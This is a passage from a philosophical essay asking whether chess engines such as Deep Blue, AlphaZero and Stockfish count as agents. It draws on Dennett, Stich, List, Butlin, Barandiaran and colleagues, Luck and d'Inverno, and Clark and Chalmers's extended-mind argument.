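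Stich's other objection is harder to answer. Dennett had conceded that if some apparent humans turned out to be puppets that Martians controlled remotely, people would have to revise their views about who has beliefs. Stich pointed out that this discovery would not make the puppets any less predictable from the intentional stance. If the puppets have no beliefs, then being predictable in this way is not enough to show that something has beliefs.

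If a hidden grandmaster had sent Deep Blue all its moves, which is close to what Kasparov suspected in 1997, the goal of winning would have explained those moves. But the goal would have been the grandmaster's, not the machine's. When goals explain a set of moves, that suggests something is pursuing those goals, but it doesn't establish that the thing producing the moves has them.

### Kasparov's mistakes about Deep Blue

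Kasparov's encounters with Deep Blue show how the intentional stance can go wrong. In the first game of their first match, which he lost on 10 February 1996, the machine pushed a pawn where he could easily take it. He wrote in Time that the move broke up his pawns and opened the board, but he saw no forced way for the machine to win the pawn back. He might have played the move himself, but he believed that computers cared too much about material to play it. He sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table".

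Kasparov was reassured to learn that Deep Blue had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later, and he exploited the usual weaknesses of computers for the rest of the match. In one game he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. The program couldn't match the position with its database and failed to find a good plan.

Kasparov's corrected explanation still ascribes goals and information to Deep Blue. He first thought that it had valued a better position above a pawn, and later that it had foreseen getting the pawn back. The two explanations lead to different predictions, because only the first suggests that the machine would also give up a pawn it could not recover within its search. So he had corrected one ascription without showing that all such ascriptions were inappropriate.

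The mistake fits Stich's own theory of how people ascribe beliefs. He thinks we imagine ourselves in other people's place and ask what would have led us to say or do the same thing, rather than comparing them with a rational ideal. This works best when their thinking resembles ours. Kasparov would have offered the pawn on general grounds, so he supposed that the machine had general grounds too.

In 1997, a move by Deep Blue puzzled people for a different reason. Kasparov had a winning position near the end of the first game of the rematch. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers who created Deep Blue, told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the computer had been calculating a move that would have prolonged the game as long as possible, but at the last second it switched to a very bad one. He said a bug had made it play a random move. The team fixed the bug before the second game,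 according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*.

Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. According to Boyd (2015), the writer Nate Silver has argued that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence and that it badly shook his confidence. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. Campbell theorized that Kasparov missed the draw because he assumed the computer would not have allowed one.

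The effect on Kasparov is disputed. His aide Mig Greengard, who had asked him about it, told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the random move did not affect his later play. Greengard said Kasparov was shocked instead by the second game, when Deep Blue avoided a trap that computers usually fell for and played a very strong move. Greengard agreed, though, that Kasparov missed the draw because he had come to trust the computer too much.

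The strong moves in the second game do not seem to have come from a fault. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell said that later programs, given enough time, could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue had played.

The random move doesn't show that Deep Blue had no goals. If a human player's hand slips and her bishop lands on the wrong square, her opponent may spend half an hour looking for a reason that doesn't exist, but she still had reasons for her other moves. Dennett's theory allows for the random move, because a prediction from the intentional stance assumes that the machine is working properly, and on that move Deep Blue wasn't.

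The episode even gives some support to the view that goals can explain an engine's play. It shows that some ascriptions of purpose are more mistaken than others, which would hardly be possible if ascribing goals were only a colourful way of talking. The random move had no purpose to find, but someone who looked for the purpose of the strong moves in the second game could succeed. Other programs that aim to win have since found the same strong moves.

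The episode does show that a strong player's impression of a single move is unreliable. One random move can look profound, but a program that played 20 in a row would look hopeless and lose. Goals have to explain an engine's play over many positions, and do so better than some alternative explanation.

### List's stricter test

The philosopher Christian List proposes a comparison of this kind in *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025). He argues that a system with free will must act towards goals on the basis of states like beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and those states must control what it does. Like Dennett, he decides whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether viewing it this way explains its behaviour well.

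List treats a good explanation as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett treats it as what agency consists in. List compares it to his driving licence, which indicates that he can drive but is not the ability itself. This helps with Stich's puppets, because it allows that someone who took them for believers had good evidence but was wrong.

List argues that people should ascribe free will to a system only if viewing it as an agent that makes choices is "explanatorily clearly superior" to not viewing it that way. He sets this higher standard because a chess computer seems at first to pass his test, and he finds it counterintuitive that such a program might have free will. The computer ranks the legal moves by an objective function and returns the top one, which looks like choosing between alternatives in pursuit of a goal.

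List argues that the chess computer fails. One can describe it as a deterministic system whose states are the possible positions, with a fixed function that leads from each position to the next. This description includes no agent or choice, and List thinks it explains the computer's behaviour as well as an explanation in terms of choice does. He reaches the same verdict about a thermostat, which one could describe as choosing to switch on the heating because it believes the room is too cold. He thinks explanations in terms of choice are often indispensable for humans. He would treat an AI system the same way as humans if it were so complex that other explanations were practically infeasible.

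In a footnote, List raises a difficulty for his own verdict. If the function can only be specified as picking the move with the highest value on the original objective function, one might argue that this description still includes a choice. One could avoid mentioning the objective by writing down a move for every position, but there are far too many positions. The description without goals is short only because it uses the objective from the description with goals.

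A program's function also explains less than it seems to. Suppose Deep Blue and several later programs all play the same move, as Campbell said they usually would. Each program's function explains only that program's choice, but the fact that the move wins a rook explains why they all chose it. List himself argues that a good explanation of an action cites whatever the action systematically varies with. A committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes, and she would have raised it even if the exact state of her brain had been slightly different. Similarly, the engines would have played some other move if this one had not won the rook, whatever the details of their code.

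List could answer that a description without goals doesn't have to be so detailed. "These programs all run a deep minimax search" also covers many engines, and it doesn't mention wanting or choosing. This seems to be the best alternative to an explanation in terms of goals, and Dennett would call it an explanation from the design stance. It is not obvious which of the two explanations is better.

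### Putting a number on it

The computer scientists Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a comparison of this kind into a calculation. They consider two ways of describing a system. A device description is a rule that leads from the system's inputs to its outputs. An agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever best serves it. Each kind of description gives some probability to the behaviour that an observer has seen. If M_g is the probability from the agent descriptions, M_d is the probability from the device descriptions, and the observer favours neither at the start, then

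probability of agent = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues call the result subjective, because it depends on which descriptions the observer considers and how much weight she gives each one in advance.

They tested the formula on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions gave the triangle the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The device descriptions made it react to whatever was in front of it and to its own last move. When the triangle ran in circles, the formula classified it as a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent descriptions made its path more than 900 times as probable as the device descriptions did. The formula still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps for a journey that needed only 36. After 100 random steps, the probability that it was a device was 0.92.

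Orseau and colleagues discuss AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, but don't calculate anything for chess. AlphaGo's policy network can play well without any search. Describing the network as a device would mean listing a great many apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas saying that it wants to win is easy. They conclude that even a system that merely reacts can strongly invite the intentional stance.

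The following chess example uses their formulas, but the example and its numbers are not theirs. Suppose an engine faces 20 different positions, each with 30 legal moves. In each position, one move is the best way to pursue the goal of winning, and the engine always plays it.

The agent description includes only this one goal, but it allows for mistakes. In this description, the engine misses the best move with some unknown probability ε, and every value of ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance. For a given ε, the probability of 20 best moves in a row is (1 − ε)^20. Averaged over all values of ε, this probability is 1/21, or about 0.048.

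The device description bases its predictions for a position only on what the engine did in that same position before. In a new position, it gives each of the 30 legal moves the same probability, 1/30. Since all 20 positions are new, the probability of the whole sequence is (1/30)^20, or about 3 × 10^-30. The formula then makes it practically certain that the engine is an agent.

The same calculation works for engines that don't always find the best move.

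| Best moves out of 20 | M_g | M_d | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/21, or about 0.048 | 2.9 × 10^−30 | almost 1 |
| 19 | 1/12,180, or about 0.00008 | 2.9 × 10^−30 | almost 1 |
| 1 | 3.9 × 10^−31 | 2.9 × 10^−30 | 0.12 |

One mistake makes the agent description much less successful, because it could not predict in which of the 20 positions the mistake would come or which of the 29 inferior moves the engine would play. But it is still far more successful than the device description, so the measure allows for the ordinary mistakes that Stich thought Dennett's ideal excluded. A program that finds the best move only once, about as often as random play would, probably counts as a device.

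### Charging for the search

The near certainty in the first two rows comes largely from a weak competitor. A device description that can only store earlier positions is reasonable for the triangle, which could be in just 24 different situations, but hopeless for chess, where new positions keep arising. A minimax program, which is a rule for getting from positions to moves, is a much better device description. If it is the program the engine runs, it predicts every move with certainty. Orseau and colleagues left the design stance out of their paper, but someone taking that stance would use such a program.

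They do provide a way to weigh programs against other descriptions. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves its weight. Suppose a simple minimax program, including the rules of chess, takes up 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. (Neither this comparison nor the example is in their paper.) Its starting weight of 2^−8,000 is far smaller than (1/30)^20, which is about 2^−98, so the program makes no difference after 20 positions.

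But each new position makes the description that relies on memory 30 times less probable, while the program remains as probable as before. After about 1,630 positions, or roughly 40 games, the program is the better device description. If the engine still always plays the best move, the program and the agent description both predict its moves almost perfectly, so further games hardly change their relative probability.

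The agent description is still more probable at that point, but only because the comparison leaves out much of what it needs to predict moves. Predicting a move from the goal of winning requires the rules of chess and some method for finding the move that best serves the goal. Written out in full, these amount to something like the minimax program. If both descriptions must include them, the two are about equally probable, and observing more games will not show which is right.

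Real engines also play inferior moves. The program predicts exactly which ones, whereas the goal of winning lets us predict only that they will be rare. If one move in ten is inferior, the agent description needs about one extra bit per position. The program would then become the shorter description overall after about 8,400 positions, or 210 games, even if the agent description's rules and search were still not counted.

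The argument so far ignores how long the program takes to run. Orseau and colleagues point out that if only length counts, describing an agent as a device adds to the description at most the length of an "interpreter", a program that can work out what any given agent would do. They therefore also considered a "speed prior", which takes account of running time when weighting programs. A minimax program may be short, but a deep search takes it a long time.

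If every doubling of the running time halves a program's weight, a search of a billion positions, which involves about 30 doublings, reduces the weight to about a billionth. The engine is then almost certainly an agent, provided the two descriptions were equally probable before this penalty. But this conclusion holds only if the agent description isn't also penalized for the time needed to find the best move, which in chess requires much the same search. Orseau and colleagues warned that such an exemption might make everything look like an agent, and suggested doubling the length that counts against an agent's goal to compensate.

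The formula therefore doesn't settle whether a chess engine is an agent until someone decides whether computing time counts, how much, and against which description. List and Dennett in effect decide this differently. List doesn't count computing time, because his function from positions to moves is available as an explanation even if nobody ever calculates its values. Dennett's opponent has to move before her clock runs out. She can't search millions of positions in her head, so the program is no use to her during the game and she has to rely on the engine's goals.

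List's exception for systems that are too complex to explain in other ways means that how much computing it takes to predict an engine matters again. Dennett wrote in 1971 that not even the designers could predict the best chess computers from their design, which suggests that those computers qualified for the exception. Today, anyone with a fast processor can run a copy of a deterministic engine to find out what it will play.

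Dennett can accept that the answer changes with the observer, because he defined intentional systems in relation to someone's attempts at prediction. This is harder for List to accept, because he regards agency as a real capacity of the system, and an engine doesn't lose a capacity when its opponent gets a faster computer. He could reply that only the evidence of agency has changed, but then something about the engine other than how well goals explain its play must determine whether it is an agent.

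## The view that an agent needs goals of its own

Many philosophers think that too many systems would count as agents if an agent only had to be predictable from its goals. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people readily attribute agency even to flat geometric shapes moving about. The philosopher Wong cites this result in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) against tests of agency that look only at behaviour, such as Dennett's. He compares those who use such tests to field biologists watching an unfamiliar species. He thinks most researchers on action work more like physiologists, looking for the inner organisation that a system needs in order to act.

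Wong holds that even a very strict test of behaviour is not enough to show that a system is an agent. He argues that people would stop calling a system an agent if they discovered that nothing inside it could support its apparent agency.

Wong also separates the question of whether a system can act at all from the question of whether a particular piece of its behaviour is an action. Wong points out that one can tell a system's normal outputs from its glitches without showing that it is active in any substantial sense. For example, a washing machine can malfunction, but that doesn't mean it acts when it works properly. Similarly, the difference between Deep Blue's strong moves and the random move its bug produced doesn't show that the strong moves were actions.

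Some say that to be an agent, an engine must have learned from the results of its own behaviour, others that it must keep itself in existence, and others that it must generate its own goals. On all three views, an engine that only behaves as if it had goals is not an agent.

### Learning from results

Unlike a glacier, a heart can fail at something, because its function is to pump blood. But nobody thinks a heart is an agent. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks what a system needs besides a function to have a goal, and looks for the answer in the system's history.

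He starts from Dretske's theory of action, which requires learning. Suppose a bird pecks at various things, finds that red pellets taste good, and learns to pick them out. A state in its visual system tracks red pellets, and that state now causes pecking because it tracks them. Dretske would say that the bird's thought governs its behaviour. A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks the cold and switches on the heating, but its makers set up that connection, so on this theory thought doesn't govern what the thermostat does.

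Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning could produce agency if evolution and design cannot. One answer is that thermostats and some plants would be agents without the learning requirement. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself and admits there is more to say, but he grants Dretske the point for the purposes of his paper. This matters for chess because the learning requirement is what excludes an engine whose designers wrote everything by hand.

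Butlin himself objects that Dretske's theory is still too broad. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, its programmers compared its answer with the correct label and adjusted the network to make that label more likely. Patterns inside the network came to track pandas and, for that reason, to cause the answer "panda". AlexNet passes Dretske's test, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

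A chess counterpart would be a network that learns to copy grandmasters. In training, it receives a position from an old game, picks a move, and is adjusted towards the move the grandmaster played. Its choice has no effect on the next position, which also comes from the collection of old games. It could become quite a good player without any feedback on where its own moves led.

Researchers call this supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system's outputs affect the next situation it faces, and its feedback is a number, called a reward, rather than the correct output. The reward may also arrive long after the output that led to it, so the system needs some way to credit its earlier choices.

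Butlin illustrates this with Q-learning, a method that one system used to learn Atari video games. Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, the system moves this estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action that currently looks best there, and γ is a factor that reduces the weight of later rewards.

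A made-up chess example shows how a reward for one move can raise the estimate for an earlier move. Suppose checkmate earns a reward of 1 and every other move earns 0, later rewards count in full (γ = 1), all estimates start at 0, and the system corrects half of each error. In its first game, the system plays a quiet king move and, after the opponent's reply, gives checkmate. The estimate for the king move stays at 0, because the move earned nothing and led to a position where every move still had an estimate of 0. The error for the checkmate is 1, so the estimate for that move rises to 0.5. When the same moves occur in the second game, the king move leads to a position where the best move has an estimate of 0.5. The error for the king move is therefore 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and its estimate rises to 0.25. The system has begun to favour the king move because it leads to a position where checkmate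 is possible.

Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental. In his view, an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. He means that information about which outputs lead to which later inputs must influence the process, and that the process must work to increase a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes, such as games.

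### Which engines have learned to win

AlphaZero appears to qualify. After each self-play game, it adjusts its estimates for the positions that occurred to fit the result. This is closer to Monte Carlo control than to Q-learning. In Monte Carlo control, a system averages the rewards that followed each of its choices, and Butlin thinks that method is enough for agency. Each adjustment of AlphaZero's network looks like supervised learning on its own, since the network is given a position and a number to match, but the number is the result of a game that AlphaZero played. Other moves would have led to other positions, and perhaps a different result.

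Deep Blue, whose evaluation was written by hand, does not qualify as an agent on this view. Butlin denies that systems are agents if they only plan with a model their programmer has supplied, because planning alone involves no learning. A robot with a built-in program for getting through one particular maze fails for the same reason, although each of its turns serves to get it out. Deep Blue also chose a move for what it led to when it gave up a pawn to win it back six moves later, but it had not learned to do so. AlphaZero also plans with rules its programmers supplied, but its own results shaped the judgements that guide its planning.

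Modern Stockfish is harder to classify. Its network learned to match a Leela network's scores through supervised learning. Butlin discusses a system trained this way to imitate a reinforcement learner, and he denies that it is an agent even if the two behave identically. The instrumental value of the moves influenced the system's training data, but its learning process was not sensitive to that value. Stockfish differs from this system because it copies evaluations instead of moves and adds its own search, but the search plans with rules it was given. Butlin's account therefore seems to imply that Leela is an agent and Stockfish is not.

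One could object that Stockfish does learn from results, if its developers count as part of the process. A developer who keeps a change only when the new version beats the old one over thousands of games preserves features of the program because they lead to wins. Butlin compares learning with natural selection, since both preserve features because of their effects. He can answer that such selection gives features functions, as natural selection did with the heart, but that to have a goal, the system itself must store information about what its outputs lead to and change in response. In Stockfish's case, the developers keep the records and make the changes.

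The program that adjusted Leela's network during training isn't part of what a player downloads, just as Stockfish's developers and their testing server aren't. If the training program still belongs to Leela's history in the relevant sense, there has to be a reason why the developers and server don't belong to Stockfish's. The best reason is probably that Leela's training ran by itself, while Stockfish's developers had to decide what to try. That difference is real, but it seems to be a matter of degree.

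### After training stops

The engine on a player's phone has usually stopped learning. Its network is a fixed file, so it will repeat a losing game if it gets the same positions and the same time to search. If an agent is anything with the capacity to learn, then AlphaZero was an agent before its first game and stopped being one when its training ended.

Butlin rejects this. He thinks agents are things that perform actions, and that an output is an action if it has the right kind of cause. An engine that can no longer learn still plays as it does because of what it learned, so it remains an agent. It became one gradually, as learning came to explain more of its moves. His view seems right about people, since a grandmaster who lost the ability to form new memories could still play chess.

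A drawback of this view is that two engines can play exactly alike even though only one of them is an agent. If a file of random numbers happened to match Leela's network digit for digit, the program using it would play Leela's moves without being an agent. Butlin accepts a similar conclusion about people, and thinks that a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance would not be an agent at first.

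Copying makes this harder to accept. The network on the phone never played a training game, but its numbers are copied from a network that did, so Butlin has to say that it inherits the right history. The mimic's numbers also derive from a reinforcement learner, through examples of its play. It is odd that copying a file should preserve agency while learning the same skill from examples does not.

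Someone could avoid these puzzles by looking only at how the system produces its output now. Butlin replies that such an account would struggle to separate AlexNet from the Atari player, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. That is a good reply for those two networks, but it is less persuasive for chess engines, most of which work through many consequences before each move.

### Keeping oneself in existence

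A different tradition takes the living cell as its model. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, to be an active source of its interactions with them, and to regulate those interactions by its own norms. They test these conditions on a range of cases.

| Case | Marks itself off? | Drives the interaction? | Follows its own norm? | Agent? |
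|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming as its metabolism requires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The requirement that an agent mark itself off from its surroundings is demanding, because the boundary cannot depend on an observer. A table, a pen and a lamp form a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A cell meets the requirement because it produces its own membrane and replaces its own parts, so its boundary would exist even if nobody had ever observed it.

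It is hard to say where a chess engine begins and ends. It could be the program, the program with its network file, the copy running in memory, or the computer as well. If two games are in progress on one laptop, a programmer may count one engine or two, depending on what she is trying to do. The software doesn't build or repair a boundary that would settle the question. Barandiaran and colleagues think that robots, too, usually get their identity from the people who use them. They require an agent to set its own boundary before it can meet their other conditions, so in their view a chess engine is already ruled out.

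The requirement that an agent drive the interaction gives a less clear result. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining it by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and still acts. They compare someone who dives off a cliff with someone who falls. In the air the two bodies obey the same laws in nearly the same way, but the diver brought about the change from standing on rock to falling freely. They express this idea in three equations:

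dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. In the third, the agent can also change some of those conditions, labelled p, for some interval T. The environment typically does nothing comparable.

When an engine captures a knight, it changes the position it will face next, but that is ordinary mutual influence of the kind the first two equations describe. The operator and the display program usually fix the conditions of the interaction, such as when the engine starts and which messages it receives. But an engine has some control over these conditions if it sets how much of its clock time to spend on a move, or if it resigns when its score drops far enough. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that in extreme cases being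 able to halt an interaction is enough. An engine could perhaps meet this requirement in a small way.

The engine most plainly fails the requirement of a norm. A tremor fails it too, because it comes from the patient's own body but isn't directed at anything. A bacterium has to keep finding nutrients or it will fall apart, so some outcomes are good or bad for it whatever an observer thinks. An engine that gets checkmated is the same as it was before the game. It has failed by the standards of its designers and its operator, but the loss isn't bad for the engine itself.

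Losses during self-play training do affect an engine, because they change its network, but wins change it too, and neither result threatens to stop the program from running. Human players also survive their defeats, but a defeat can still affect them in other ways. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that people take many norms from their society. Such a norm becomes a person's own when she has internalised it and success or failure affects her, for instance by changing her identity in the eyes of others. Kasparov had a great deal at stake in this sense when he played Deep Blue in 1997, and the program had nothing at stake.

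A chess engine might have something to lose if it entered tournaments, paid for its server with the prize money and moved itself to new hardware when the old machine began to fail, because its victories would then help to sustain it. A program that deleted itself after three defeats would not be enough, because the threat would come from a rule that someone else had added, and winning would do nothing to maintain the program. Barandiaran and colleagues intend their definition to apply beyond living organisms, and Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that their conditions don't mention being alive. No chess engine in ordinary use comes close to sustaining itself by winning.

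One may ask why keeping oneself in existence should matter so much to agency. Wong warns that accounts based on the make-up of familiar agents can be chauvinistic, and that anyone who excludes other designs needs a reason to think they cannot support agency. Barandiaran and colleagues offer a reason. They argue that if a norm doesn't arise from the system, an observer must have assigned it, and the system has no goal independent of what the observer thinks.

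Butlin's account casts doubt on the choice between upkeep and an observer's opinion as the source of a system's standard of success. A system's history of learning is as much a fact about it as its metabolism, and might set that standard instead. The two accounts disagree about AlphaZero, which passes Butlin's test but fails the one set by Barandiaran and colleagues. They also seem to disagree about a bacterium that swims towards food by an inherited mechanism. Barandiaran and colleagues count it as an agent, but it seems to fail Butlin's test because it has learned nothing.

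### Choosing goals

A classification scheme from computer science puts chess engines and coffee cups in the same category. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines an object as anything with a set of features and a set of things it can do. An agent is an object with at least one goal, and an autonomous agent also has motivations.

An unused cup on a table is only an object. When someone fills it with coffee, it becomes her agent because it serves her goal of storing the coffee. Luck and d'Inverno claim only that the cup satisfies this goal, not that it possesses it. Whether the cup counts as an agent can depend on who is looking. A waiter may leave a half-full cup of tea if he thinks it is storing the customer's drink, but clear it away if he thinks nobody wants it.

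By this definition, a thing is an agent when it serves someone's purpose, so an engine is an object while it sits unused on a disk and an agent while a grandmaster prepares an opening with it. An engine can then be both a tool and an agent, but we learn little about the engine by calling it an agent. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier makes a similar complaint about a definition that covers anything that changes its surroundings, including earthquakes. She prefers to reserve "agent" for things with some control over what they do, so that it makes sense to say something is up to them.

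Autonomy in Luck and d'Inverno's scheme corresponds to her stricter notion. If every goal came from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own goals. They do this from motivations, which are desires or preferences that give rise to goals without being derived from them. Greed, for example, is a motivation that supplies a reason for the goal of robbing a bank. Unlike the goal, greed doesn't describe a particular state of affairs to bring about.

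An engine produces something like new goals as it searches. It may try to win a rook and, a few moves later, to promote a pawn. But these goals only serve the goal of winning, which its designers gave it. Winning is a describable state of affairs, like a successful robbery, but the engine has no motive for pursuing it comparable to a robber's greed. It never adopts the goal of winning out of ambition, or decides to draw quickly because it is tired.

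Motivations wouldn't be difficult to add, though. Luck and d'Inverno describe a factory robot with motivations of achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). When its battery runs low, it can switch its goal from fitting a tyre to recharging. By the same standard, a chess program that offered a draw to save its battery might be autonomous. But the robot's motivation to fit tyres surely came from whoever built it.

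### Where goals come from

People who regard engines as tools can argue that an engine's goal of winning is derived, meaning that the engine has it only because a designer or operator gave it. They can say the same about the robot's motivations and about AlphaZero, which learned to increase its rewards after DeepMind decided that winning would count as success.

The main reply is that human goals have outside causes too. Evolution made people hungry, sociable and fond of winning, and parents and teachers shaped many of their other goals. Yet nobody infers that a woman's hunger belongs to natural selection and not to her. Butlin similarly observes that every real system that learns got its way of learning from either natural selection or a designer, so requiring that nothing outside had shaped the learning would rule out all of them, including people.

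A chess engine's goal and a person's cannot differ only in that a designer has intentions and evolution does not, because parents have intentions too. A parent can have a goal before the child does, just as DeepMind had the engine's goal first. Suppose a father wants a champion in the family and trains his daughter from the age of four until she wants nothing more than to win. He planned her ambition as deliberately as any programmer, but when she is 25 and preparing for a tournament, the ambition is hers, and it would still be hers if he died.

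By then, she controls the goal. She can notice that chess is making her miserable and weigh her ambition against friendship or sleep. She can lose interest or take up medicine. Her father may object, but he can't simply replace the goal. An engine's operator often can. In a simple minimax engine, reversing the sign of every evaluation makes the program seek the positions it used to avoid. It will then search just as carefully for ways to give away its queen. Nothing in the program counts against the change, because the program has no other concern that conflicts with losing.

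A self-play engine's goal is harder to remove because it is spread through millions of numbers. If someone reversed only the final comparison of results, the trained policy would still favour moves that used to win, and the network would need new training before it played well for the new goal. But this resembles a habit more than a commitment, because the network doesn't defend the old goal or have any reason to prefer it.

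Whether a system can control a goal now therefore seems a better test of whether the goal is its own than where the goal came from. But such control shouldn't be required for every kind of agency. A spider probably cannot reconsider whether to catch flies, and a person cannot decide to stop being thirsty, but both may act as agents when they pursue what they need. Control over goals distinguishes autonomous agents from other agents, and existing chess engines lack it. Someone who denies that an engine is an agent at all needs a different reason, such as that it doesn't learn or that nothing is at stake for it.

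### Blame, praise and moral status

Holding an agent morally responsible for an action means thinking that praise, blame or punishment would be appropriate. Sripada uses this definition in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* to ask whether an agent with a reinforcement learning architecture could be responsible for what it does. The question is natural because such a system changes in response to rewards and penalties, and people punish partly in the hope of causing change.

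But we can correct something without holding it responsible, as a piano tuner does with strings. Blame makes most sense when its target could understand what it did wrong and could have given weight to the reasons against it. Butlin's deliberately minimal account of agency doesn't require reflection on one's own motives, so AlphaZero can satisfy it without being an appropriate target for blame. The conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues don't require these abilities either, since a bacterium meets them. Luck and d'Inverno count a cup as an agent, though nobody would blame it for a spill.

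Van Lier discusses the worry that machines may open a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody had enough control over it to be held responsible. Chess engines currently give little cause for this worry. If a coach passes on an engine's bad evaluation and her pupil loses, she chose to rely on the engine and could have checked. If a player cheats, he decided to consult the engine. The engine's control over its own goals would begin to matter to the arbiter if it had adopted the goal of helping the player by itself and sent moves to his phone unasked.

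Moral status differs from responsibility. A baby cannot be blamed for anything, but people must consider what is good or bad for her. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin says that sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, is arguably sufficient for moral status and may be necessary for it. He starts from the idea that such experiences represent things as good or bad, or as things to obtain or avoid.

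An engine's score can look like a representation of that kind, because the search tends to avoid positions to which Leela's network assigns a low value. But Butlin treats consciousness as a separate requirement, and a low number can guide a search without anything feeling bad. If every score that guided a choice were a pleasant or unpleasant experience, a person working through the small minimax table with a pencil would be creating such experiences.

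Some philosophers think that agency might give a being moral status even without feelings, but this is most plausible for a being with projects that others could frustrate. Stopping an engine halfway through a search frustrates the project of the grandmaster waiting for the answer, but it is hard to identify anyone else it harms. In self-play, the same network plays both sides, so it is hard even to say who loses when one side is checkmated.

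## The view that player and engine act as one system

In 1989 Kasparov told an interviewer that a machine would always be "a tool to help the player work and prepare" (translated in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*). In 1998 he played a match in which each player had a computer beside the board, and he described the idea as humans and machines playing as partners. If they are partners, it may be a mistake to ask whether the engine alone has goals. Perhaps the grandmaster and the engine together are the agent, since the grandmaster has goals and the engine finds moves.

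The view that player and engine act as one system could mean that the engine becomes part of the player's own mind, or that the two form a team, like two people carrying a piano. The first idea is bolder, and a well-known argument supports it.

### Minds that include a notebook

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that thinking can extend outside the head. They began with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, before they have decided where to put it.

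Suppose that an implant in the player's brain turned the image as fast as the button does. Clark and Chalmers thought that we would count the implant's work as part of her thinking, and that the button's position outside her head is no reason to treat it differently. They call a person and a device a coupled system when each affects the other and both help determine what the person does. Taking the device away makes the person perform worse, just as losing part of her brain would.

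They then extended the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They concluded that Otto himself is best regarded as a system made up of his body and his notebook.

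Four features make Otto's case a clear one, and we can check whether each applies to a grandmaster who prepares with an engine and saves her conclusions in an openings file.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | Her engine | Her opening file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant | Yes | At home only | At home only |
| Can get at it without difficulty | Yes | At home only | At home only |
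| Automatically accepts what it contains | Yes | No | Mostly |
| It contains what it does because the person accepted it earlier | Yes | No | Yes |

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last feature is necessary, but they considered the first three crucial. The engine meets those three poorly. Otto can be without his notebook in the shower and still keep his beliefs, but Clark and Chalmers admitted there might be a problem if he often lacked it when he needed it. A grandmaster has no access to her engine during any tournament game she plays at the board.

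The grandmaster also doesn't accept the engine's moves automatically, because she has learned when to distrust them. An amateur who believes every score on the screen is more like Otto. The engine would then be part of the amateur's mind and not the grandmaster's, even though she works with it while he only repeats what it shows. That may be the right result for a theory of belief, since most people trust their memories without knowing how memory works, but it doesn't fit the idea of a partnership.

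The four features may be the wrong test for an engine, though. The philosopher Gertler points out that the argument has two parts, one about processing outside the brain, as in a calculator, and one about beliefs stored outside it. An engine is more like the calculator, so the relevant question is whether we would call its search thinking if it happened in the player's head.

If a grandmaster could consciously examine 50 million positions a second, we would surely count that search as part of her thinking. But if someone implanted Stockfish in her brain, she would not experience the search. A move and a score would just occur to her. Strong players have similar hunches that they often can't explain, so the comparison gives some support to Clark and Chalmers's view. But her own hunches come from years of play and change as she learns, while the implant's would not change with her experience.

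### The rook move against Novikov

In *Garry Kasparov Is a Cyborg, or What ChessBase Teaches Us about Technology*, Hartmann (2008) gives the most detailed account of a player and an engine as one system. He describes how the American master Tim Mirabile prepared for a game against Grandmaster Igor Novikov at the 2002 Nassau Chess Club Championship.

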